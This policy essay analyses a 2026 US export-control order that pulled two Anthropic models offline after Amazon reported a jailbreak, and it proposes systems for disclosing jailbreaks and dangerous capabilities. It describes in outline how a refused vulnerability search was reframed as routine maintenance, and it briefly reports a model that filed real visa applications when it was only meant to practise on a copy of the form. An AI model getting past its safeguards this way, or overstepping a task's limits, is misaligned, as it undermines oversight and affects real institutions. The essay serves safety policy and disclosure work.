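Sacks gave the government's account under his own name, but he was relaying what other people had said. The two accounts of the refusal may also differ less than they appear to. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was too minor to justify a withdrawal, and officials who wanted the model offline within hours could have taken that as a refusal.

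### How the models came back

Anthropic's senior technical staff went to Washington that weekend. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the partners were over 100 US companies and federal agencies.

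Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after the Commerce Department evaluated "the diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

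### A private letter with worldwide effect

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, can send one to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before making a public rule.

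Lawyers could only guess at the legal basis until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. The letter relied on two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One concerns items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

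Earlier letters had generally restricted dealings with particular buyers, but this one covered foreign nationals everywhere, including citizens of US allies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to apply the military-intelligence provision regardless of country or use. The letter could apply inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country. The rule exempts permanent residents.

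It is doubtful whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Someone in Paris who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the model's weights stay on the servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS advised companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked this power.

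The government could reply that access gives away part of the technology, because a rival can train a copy on a model's answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. Skilled engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover finished programs.

Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government's legal authority was at least plausible. The export rules define "technology" so broadly that they arguably cover some dangerous answers from an AI model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never need to decide whether the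 order was lawful.

The letter also went through fewer checks than an ordinary licence application, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the three departments had not reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require them to.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic based its argument on a comparison with other models. In its tests, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could also reproduce the one exploit Fable 5 had demonstrated. The company had an obvious interest in this result, and outsiders couldn't repeat the comparison because Amazon had not published its report.

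More than 80 security experts sided with Anthropic and had signed an open letter by 15 June asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* quotes the letter as saying that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Most signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence of other models' abilities than of Amazon's findings.

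Katie Moussouris had read it because Anthropic asked for an outside opinion. Anthropic was not paying Moussouris, according to an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris argues there was no bypass. Fable 5 had refused to look for security problems in some code but agreed to do related work when the researchers presented it as routine maintenance. They then needed several manual steps to produce scripts that tested the repairs. Defenders do this kind of work every day, and Moussouris thinks a model should help them with it.

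This is a good argument that the jailbreak did little harm, but a weaker argument that it wasn't a jailbreak. The model did much of what it had just refused to do, and Anthropic itself calls the method a bypass. Anthropic places the behaviour in its safety margin of probably harmless requests, but its draft severity scale includes a grade even for jailbreaks that add nothing to existing tools.

The government gave several reasons for treating the jailbreak as more serious. In his letter, Lutnick mentioned the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models, but he did not say what those users could do with them. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Sacks argued more specifically that because the two models are the same underneath,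 a hole in Fable's safeguards might give the public access to Mythos's hacking abilities, which he compared to a cyberweapon. According to CyberScoop, officials also reasoned that if American researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries could too.

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. The government wanted to strengthen its defences before anyone released a model at that level. Accounts of what Semafor's source said about China differ. Nolan writes that officials suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak, while Tom's Hardware writes that they suspected it of accessing Mythos. Neither article describes any evidence.

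Anthropic was arguing about what the jailbreak had produced, while the government worried about what it might lead to. Testing weaker models is a good way to assess what the jailbreak produced, but it can't rule out that someone could have extended the method. But there is little public evidence that anyone could. Security expert Alex Stamos pointed out in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that Fable 5 would not search the whole Linux kernel for security bugs on request, and that Amazon didn't claim it would. Only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks.

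The government's own testers might have settled the question. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the body that does such assessments. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's experts thought highly of safeguards that the order treated as inadequate. CAISI may have reached this view only after the order, or officials may have thought that even very strong safeguards were not enough for this model. Outsiders can't tell, because CAISI was no longer publishing its evaluations.

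### What the fix cost

Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported method over 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, according to Anthropic, the model may reveal something, but not enough to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, not other ways of asking for the same thing.

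As a result, defenders face more false alarms, as Moussouris predicted, and Anthropic has not said how many more. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that the false alarms hurt the organisations that most need help, since most of them will never qualify for Mythos. To avoid a similar order, other American developers may also make their safeguards too strict.

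The fix's benefit is less clear. Opus 4.8, which answers the blocked requests, could also find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so for those flaws the fix mostly sends an attacker from one capable model to another. It may be more useful against a future jailbreak that starts the same way and goes further.

### What the secrecy protected

There was little need to keep the jailbreak secret. Anthropic described it in general terms on the night of the order, and Moussouris gave more detail within days. Attackers gained little from either account, because they could get the same results from other models without a bypass. The order had already alerted them that something was wrong with Fable 5, since so many people used the model that its withdrawal was bound to be noticed.

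Evidence of Chinese access would be a better reason for secrecy. If officials had learned of the access from an informant or an intercepted message, publishing the details could have exposed their source. But Anthropic was in the best position to check the suspicion, because it had kept the Fable 5 conversations. Officials could have asked it to examine certain accounts or dates without revealing how they had chosen them. By not raising the subject, they may have missed a chance to find out whether they were right.

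Most of the government's reasoning could have been public. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence supported the order, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what it would take to lift the restrictions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Few of the answers would have helped an attacker, and the members offered to discuss sensitive matters in a classified meeting. Other developers needed the answers to judge whether their own models might face similar restrictions.

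### What earlier notice would have changed

If Amazon did promptly notify Anthropic, it followed the first step of coordinated disclosure. But Anthropic had no agreed period to respond before the report reached the White House. A day or two would have been enough to try the same tasks on weaker models, though probably not to train the new classifier, which took up to 18 days. Anthropic had made a first comparison by the evening of 12 June, and CAISI could have repeated it over the weekend.

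Anthropic can adjust the size of its safety margin, as it explained in a later post. As a stopgap, it could also have widened the margin for a few days and sent more cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 while the two sides investigated. This would have annoyed some users, but much less than losing the model.

Extra time would have helped only if the two sides had used it to agree on how serious the jailbreak was. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first said "this is not a real issue". Anthropic may have been right, but it was judging its own product, and officials had little reason to rely on its judgment. An independent test would have given both sides better evidence for discussing the jailbreak's severity.

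Earlier notice of the jailbreak would also have done little to address the government's other concerns. The order covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. A way around Fable 5's safeguards was no reason to take Mythos 5 away from those partners. That part of the order makes more sense as a response to the dispute over foreign partners.

A narrower order could have avoided some of the damage. Rozenshtein warned that barring Anthropic's foreign employees might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick's second letter exempted those employees after two weeks, but only for Mythos 5. The order may also make people less willing to share findings. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Nolan that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Anyone outside an AI company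 who finds even a minor jailbreak now has to consider that reporting it could take the model away from everyone who uses it.

### If the finding had been grave

Suppose Amazon had instead found a universal jailbreak that let any Fable 5 user find unknown vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack, as Mythos can. Leaving the model running during a 30-day embargo would have been reckless. Even a weekend of meetings might have been too long a delay. A developer can switch off a hosted model for everyone at once, so in a case like this it should do that before debating the details.

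Officials have to act before they know how serious a finding is. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that it is grave, and that leaving a grave jailbreak open for a day would do 100 times as much damage as switching off the model for a day. The expected damage from leaving the model on is then five times the damage from a pause (0.05 × 100), so they should pause. If a day of testing reduces the chance to 0.5%, the expected damage falls to half the damage from a pause, and they should restore the model. These numbers are illustrative, but by the same reasoning a short pause can be reasonable even if the finding turns out to be trivial, while an 18-day shutdown is much harder to justify.

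A grave finding would justify acting quickly, but it would also make withholding details from the developer more harmful. Anthropic would need the full method immediately, to block it and search for people who had used it. Other developers would need a private warning in case the method worked on their models. Once Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic could tell the public that a serious jailbreak existed without helping anyone use it on that model. Only the method would need to stay secret for longer.

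In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the United States has neither a trusted process for evaluating such findings nor proportionate remedies. One intermediate remedy would be to block all cybersecurity requests and keep the model available for other uses, though this would fail if the jailbreak also bypassed the block. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, and Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that export restrictions on AI models may sometimes be warranted. Both want clear rules for using these powers.

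### What Anthropic promised the government

When the controls ended, Anthropic made several commitments to share information. It promised to:

- give officials early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release;
- quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and notify the appropriate officials;
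- share the safeguards it builds in response, so that the government can test them independently;
- send its reports on threats to the government before publishing them;
- take part in the government's new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities.

It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a voluntary industry standard.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June describes the commitments differently. According to DW, the letter said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for releasing its models, and report "any malicious activity". Taken literally, this would include every attempted scam, even one that involved no jailbreak. Anthropic's wording covers significant jailbreaks even if nobody has misused them, which the state AI laws generally don't require it to report. But the company decides which jailbreaks are significant,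 and it set no deadline for reporting them. It promised to tell the government about them, but did not promise to tell its customers, most other developers or the public.

These promises are not entirely voluntary. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Kessler later told the House committee that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order. A company that could lose its best model for reporting too little has good reason to report almost everything. Officials would then receive many more findings like Amazon's and need a reliable way to tell which ones were serious.

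## How could the conflicting rules be made to fit together?

Researchers have proposed a clearinghouse for jailbreak reports and an early-warning system for dangerous capabilities. Two further changes, reports limited to what each recipient needs and written rules for ordering a company to delay a disclosure, could draw on existing practice in intelligence, aviation and finance. All four would cost little compared with what AI companies spend on their models, but getting companies and governments to accept decisions they don't control is harder.

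### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to do for jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software vulnerabilities. It would accept reports all year from anyone who passed an identity check. Its staff would grade each jailbreak against a rubric written with input from the leading developers, and outside specialists would check whether the model's answers were dangerous. The organisation would then warn every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Once the embargo ended, the finder could publish the jailbreak, receive credit and collect a bounty. The public would see how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them.

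Participating developers would fund the bounties, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say who would pay the staff. The best available guide to the cost is *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024), which estimates that a similar office would spend about $8 million a year, mostly on 15 staff, to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That is $8,000 to $80,000 per report. A jailbreak clearinghouse might cost more because its staff would have to reproduce attacks, but the industry could afford it. The Frontier Model Forum has allocated over $10 million to AI security research and evaluations, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026).

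Independence is harder to secure. If six companies shared the cost equally, any of them could threaten to leave after a harsh grade. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. One precedent is FINRA, a private body that oversees US brokers and can fine them. Brokers fund it, but those who deal with the public generally have to belong, and the SEC supervises it. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has proposed a similar body to test AI models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing one in September.

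The clearinghouse would also hold working attacks on every leading model. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by keeping no central store, but a grader has to see the prompt to reproduce the jailbreak. The clearinghouse could keep prompts on computers with no internet connection and delete each one after the fix passed its tests. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to host shared datasets that developers can use to train their classifiers, and those would be permanent collections of jailbreaks. The clearinghouse should at least store these datasets separately from unfixed cases. The identity check would also turn away finders who will only report anonymously.

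Developers might not accept the grades, since they already dispute FAR.AI's severity ratings. The clearinghouse would also have no power to make them fix anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that each developer promise to join a shared severity scale if its competitors do, so that none is alone in publishing bad results. Even then, the statistics could mislead, because a company that invites thousands of people to test its model will probably receive more reports than one that discourages testing. The time taken to fix a jailbreak is a fairer comparison, since it is measured from when the company learns of the problem.

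CNAS would give much of this work to the government instead. CAISI and the NSA would receive jailbreak reports, reproduce the attacks and grade them on four measures. One is depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a whole conversation or a long task that the model carries out by itself. The government would match its response to the grade, from asking for a patch to checking users' identities or cutting off public access. Developers would find these grades much harder to ignore. But the two agencies would also authorise public disclosure, and CAISI has stopped publishing even its own evaluations, so a finder could wait indefinitely for permission.

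### Antitrust law

Competitors that agree on how to respond to a threat may worry about breaking antitrust law. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that members of the Frontier Model Forum have been cautious even about discussing how to detect "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. They haven't discussed countering it at all. SpaceXAI and smaller developers aren't Forum members, so they have fewer ways to cooperate.

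A bill introduced in Congress on 23 July would protect companies that share information or help each other in good faith to address listed AI risks, including AI assistance with biological weapons. It would also protect agreements to delay a model. Companies would have to prove their good faith and would remain liable for price-fixing and boycotts. The bill's summary, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026), adds that they would have to give the Justice Department written notice before any coordinated action. If a joint embargo counted as coordinated action, the clearinghouse would need a standard notice ready to send within hours.

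### Early warning of dangerous capabilities

A developer can often block a jailbreak, but other people may have to prepare for a dangerous capability. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts and proposed a system to give those people as much time as possible before the public learns of the capability. Finders would report to a coordinator, ideally a US government office created by Congress. The coordinator would pass important findings to working groups of "defenders", each led by an agency that knows the field. For example, the health department would lead the group on biological weapons, and the cybersecurity agency CISA would lead the one on cyberattacks.

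In one invented example, academics discover that a new AI design tool could help someone develop a more dangerous virus. The tool's designs might also get past the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. The coordinator alerts health and defence officials, who confirm the finding in a laboratory. The developer restricts access to the tool, and manufacturers start work on better checks. People who are much less careful might have a similar tool within six to 12 months, so the warning gives defenders about that long to prepare.

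Reports would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods. Defenders don't need these, and a thief could use them to build a competing model.

Many of the experts thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. If companies risk a penalty for failing to report, vague definitions encourage them to report everything. O'Brien and colleagues note that the CyberTipline, the US system for reporting child sexual abuse material, has had problems managing its reports. They suggest sorting findings by what officials should do about them, with labels such as "track", "attend" and "act". Officials could still miss a danger that grew through many small improvements, none large enough to require action.

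The law can also punish people for checking a finding. Someone who prompts a model to work out nuclear secrets, for example, might commit a crime by receiving the answer. A coordinator would therefore need legal protection for finders as well as a reporting form.

### What exists so far

When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, an executive order required US developers to report some test results to the Commerce Department. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Developers now brief CAISI voluntarily, and the new US clearinghouse handles software vulnerabilities, not AI capabilities.

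The companies have built more of the system among themselves. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, members have shared jailbreak collections and improvements to their safety measures under their 2025 agreement, which also covers dangerous capabilities. They may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum plans to try sharing with other developers and to explore channels for sharing with governments.

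In October 2026 the White House's AI task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Anthropic had just disclosed that one of its models, supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form, had found the real website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process. But a process for breaches and other incidents may not cover a dangerous capability that nobody has misused. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on 30 November that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

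None of these arrangements gives an independent researcher a protected way to report a dangerous capability, or commits anyone to warn DNA manufacturers. People disagree about how to fill these gaps:

- Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, told Congress in June that strengthening existing channels would be faster than building new institutions. The Forum's own channel is one of them.
- Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025), in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, want officials to prepare a plan for compulsory sharing in case voluntary sharing fails.
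- *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) goes further. Developers would have to report any event that weakened their "national security case", the argument that a model is safe enough to deploy. That could include a universal jailbreak that nobody had used.
- Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposes a classified centre where the government and companies would exchange intelligence, starting with biology.

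Hersman's centre could tell developers what real weapons programmes are trying to do, which developers can't learn from their own tests. However, few company employees would have security clearances, and all of them would be US citizens, so some of the engineers who had to fix a model might not be allowed to read the warning.

### One report in several versions

Hersman wants the centre to issue less secret "tear line" versions of its reports, as intelligence agencies do, and to lower the classification of the originals after set periods.

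Ordinary reports could work in a similar way. A finder would complete one form, with the flaw's existence, severity, outline and exact content in separately encrypted parts. Each recipient would get the keys only to the parts it needed. A developer needs the exact prompt to fix its model, while a regulator can usually start with the severity, the affected models and the dates. A DNA manufacturer needs to know which orders to check, but not how anyone got past the model's safeguards. Splitting reports this way would limit what each recipient could leak. If each holder of the exact prompt had, say, an independent 2% chance of leaking it, giving it to six organisations instead of 25 would cut the overall risk of a leak from about 40% to 11%. FLARE-AI and the EU's proposed single reporting point would save people from filing the same report repeatedly.

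The software for this would be fairly cheap, but someone would have to decide who needs which information, and could get it wrong. A regulator that sees only a severity grade has to trust whoever assigned it, so it should be able to inspect the prompt at the clearinghouse without taking a copy.

The Frontier Model Forum raises a different objection in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). If sharing a finding with other companies also triggers a duty to report it to a regulator, companies will share less. A single form that goes to both the companies and the regulator could have this effect.

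Aviation reduces this problem by handling mistakes and accidents separately. American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes identifying details and has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A separate, independent board investigates accidents. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for a voluntary AI incident hub partly inspired by the pilots' system.

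Pilots' reports of their own mistakes are a close comparison for a jailbreak that nobody has misused. A developer could report the jailbreak without admitting a violation, but would still have to report any harm separately. Anonymity would work less well for developers than for pilots, because there are so few leading developers that readers might guess which one was involved. A detailed jailbreak report could also help an attacker, whereas a pilot's account of a mistake is unlikely to help anyone cause a crash.

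AI also lacks an equivalent of the accident board. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

### Rules for ordering a delay

Layers don't help when a law requires a company to disclose something that a government agency wants to keep secret. For these cases, a law could set out how an agency orders a delay:

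1. A named official signs an order that states which facts the company must withhold, from whom and until when.
2. The order expires after a short period, such as 14 days. The official can renew it only up to a fixed maximum.
3. A judge or other reviewer outside the agency decides within two or three days whether the order can stand. A lawyer with a security clearance argues for disclosure, so that the reviewer doesn't hear only the agency's side.
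4. Nobody can penalise the company for a delay that the order required, but the company loses this protection if it misleads people in the meantime.
5. After the order ends, the government publishes its length and general reason, and says whether the company asked for it.

The last requirement matters because a company might welcome an order that hides an embarrassing failure. The order should also never stop a company from fixing the flaw or warning people whose help it needs to fix it.

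The SEC's rule for delaying disclosures to investors already requires a written finding and limits each delay, but it doesn't require an outside review. Banking rules are a closer comparison for protecting the company that reports. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which O'Brien and colleagues cite as a model for their coordinator. Federal law protects a bank from lawsuits over making a report. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and unlike a delay order, this secrecy has no fixed end.

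An on-call reviewer and a few lawyers with security clearances would not cost much, but an American law can't protect a company from a European regulator. The EU could agree to recognise a foreign order once an authority in a member state had reviewed and confirmed it. Until the EU agreed to this, a company could still face duties that truly conflict.

### A biological jailbreak on three companies' models

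Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gets three companies' models to help with biological weapons. Companies A and B run their models only on their own servers. Company C runs its model on its own servers but has also published the weights. All three have signed the EU's code of practice, and there is no evidence that anyone has been harmed.

Suppose also that all four changes are in place. The clearinghouse normally tells the public within seven days that a serious jailbreak exists, and it embargoes the outline for 45 days.

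| Day | What happens | Who learns something new | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The researcher files a report with the weapons instructions removed | The clearinghouse | Existence, severity, outline and exact prompt |
| 1 | The clearinghouse reproduces the jailbreak on all three models and gives it the highest grade | Companies A, B and C, and one government laboratory | The same |
| 1 | The clearinghouse sends a shorter notice to other authorities | The EU's AI Office and US officials | Existence and severity |
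| 2 | The laboratory finds that one answer would help an amateur past a difficult step | DNA manufacturers | Which orders to check, but nothing about the jailbreak |
| 3 | Company A blocks the jailbreak; B and C temporarily block most biology questions | Nobody | Nothing |
| 5 | A security agency is tracking a group that tried the same method; an official orders 14 days of silence | Nobody | Nothing |
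| 7 | The reviewer shortens the order to end on day 12 and exempts the AI Office | The AI Office | Outline, and how it affects each company's risk report |
| 10 | B and C finish their fixes, and the clearinghouse tests them | Companies that host C's model | Existence, severity and a filter to install |
| 12 | The order ends | Customers and the public | Existence, severity, affected models and dates |
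| 45 | The embargo ends | Vetted researchers | Outline |
| 45 | The clearinghouse updates its statistics, and the government publishes a notice about the order | The public | How long each fix took, and why there was a delay |

The reviewer's decision on day 7 prevents a true conflict, because the companies would probably have to update the risk reports they gave the AI Office, and the original order would have stopped them. The order never prevented B from fixing its model, even though the suspects might notice that their method no longer worked.

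The clearinghouse limits the outline to vetted researchers because nobody can fix the copies of C's model that people have already downloaded. If the vulnerability had affected only A and B, the clearinghouse could have published the outline on day 45. It should review the restriction every year. The exact prompt and the weapons instructions stay secret.

The existing proposals would handle this case differently. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would also tell governments and developers at the same time. CNAS would let government agencies decide when the public could hear, so the researcher might still be waiting on day 45. The Frontier Model Forum's current agreement would give C no right to a warning if C weren't a member. Hersman's centre would probably classify the laboratory's finding on day 2 and then have to write a tear-line version for the DNA manufacturers.

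O'Brien and colleagues want defenders to have as much time as possible, which could mean staying silent for months while manufacturers improve their checks. If the jailbreak and the laboratory's findings are kept in separate layers, the public can learn on day 12 that a jailbreak existed, while the laboratory's findings stay secret during the months manufacturers need.

The disagreement over who can stop publication is harder to settle. A fixed publication date, with the option of a short, reviewable delay order, seems better than requiring government permission to publish. An agency with a good reason can still get more time, but it can't keep the jailbreak secret by failing to answer.

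### If the prompt leaks

If the exact prompt instead appears on a public forum on day 2, before any company has blocked it, the companies should stop their models from answering biology questions within hours, or switch the models off if the jailbreak gets past that block. They should tell the public immediately which models are affected and search stored conversations for anyone who has used the prompt. An order on day 5 to hide the jailbreak's existence would be pointless, though the agency could still protect what it knew about the group.

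Nobody could stop people from using the prompt on their own copies of C's model. The DNA manufacturers' checks would then be one of the few remaining protections, so the manufacturers would need their warning that day, even if the laboratory hadn't finished its work. The weapons instructions should stay secret, because many people who have the prompt may not have gotten a useful answer with it.

Investigators could start with the six parties that held the prompt: the researcher, the clearinghouse, the three companies and the laboratory. If the thief got it from the clearinghouse, they might also have every other unfixed jailbreak in its files. The clearinghouse would then have to warn all the affected developers the same day, and some of them might have to switch off their models too.
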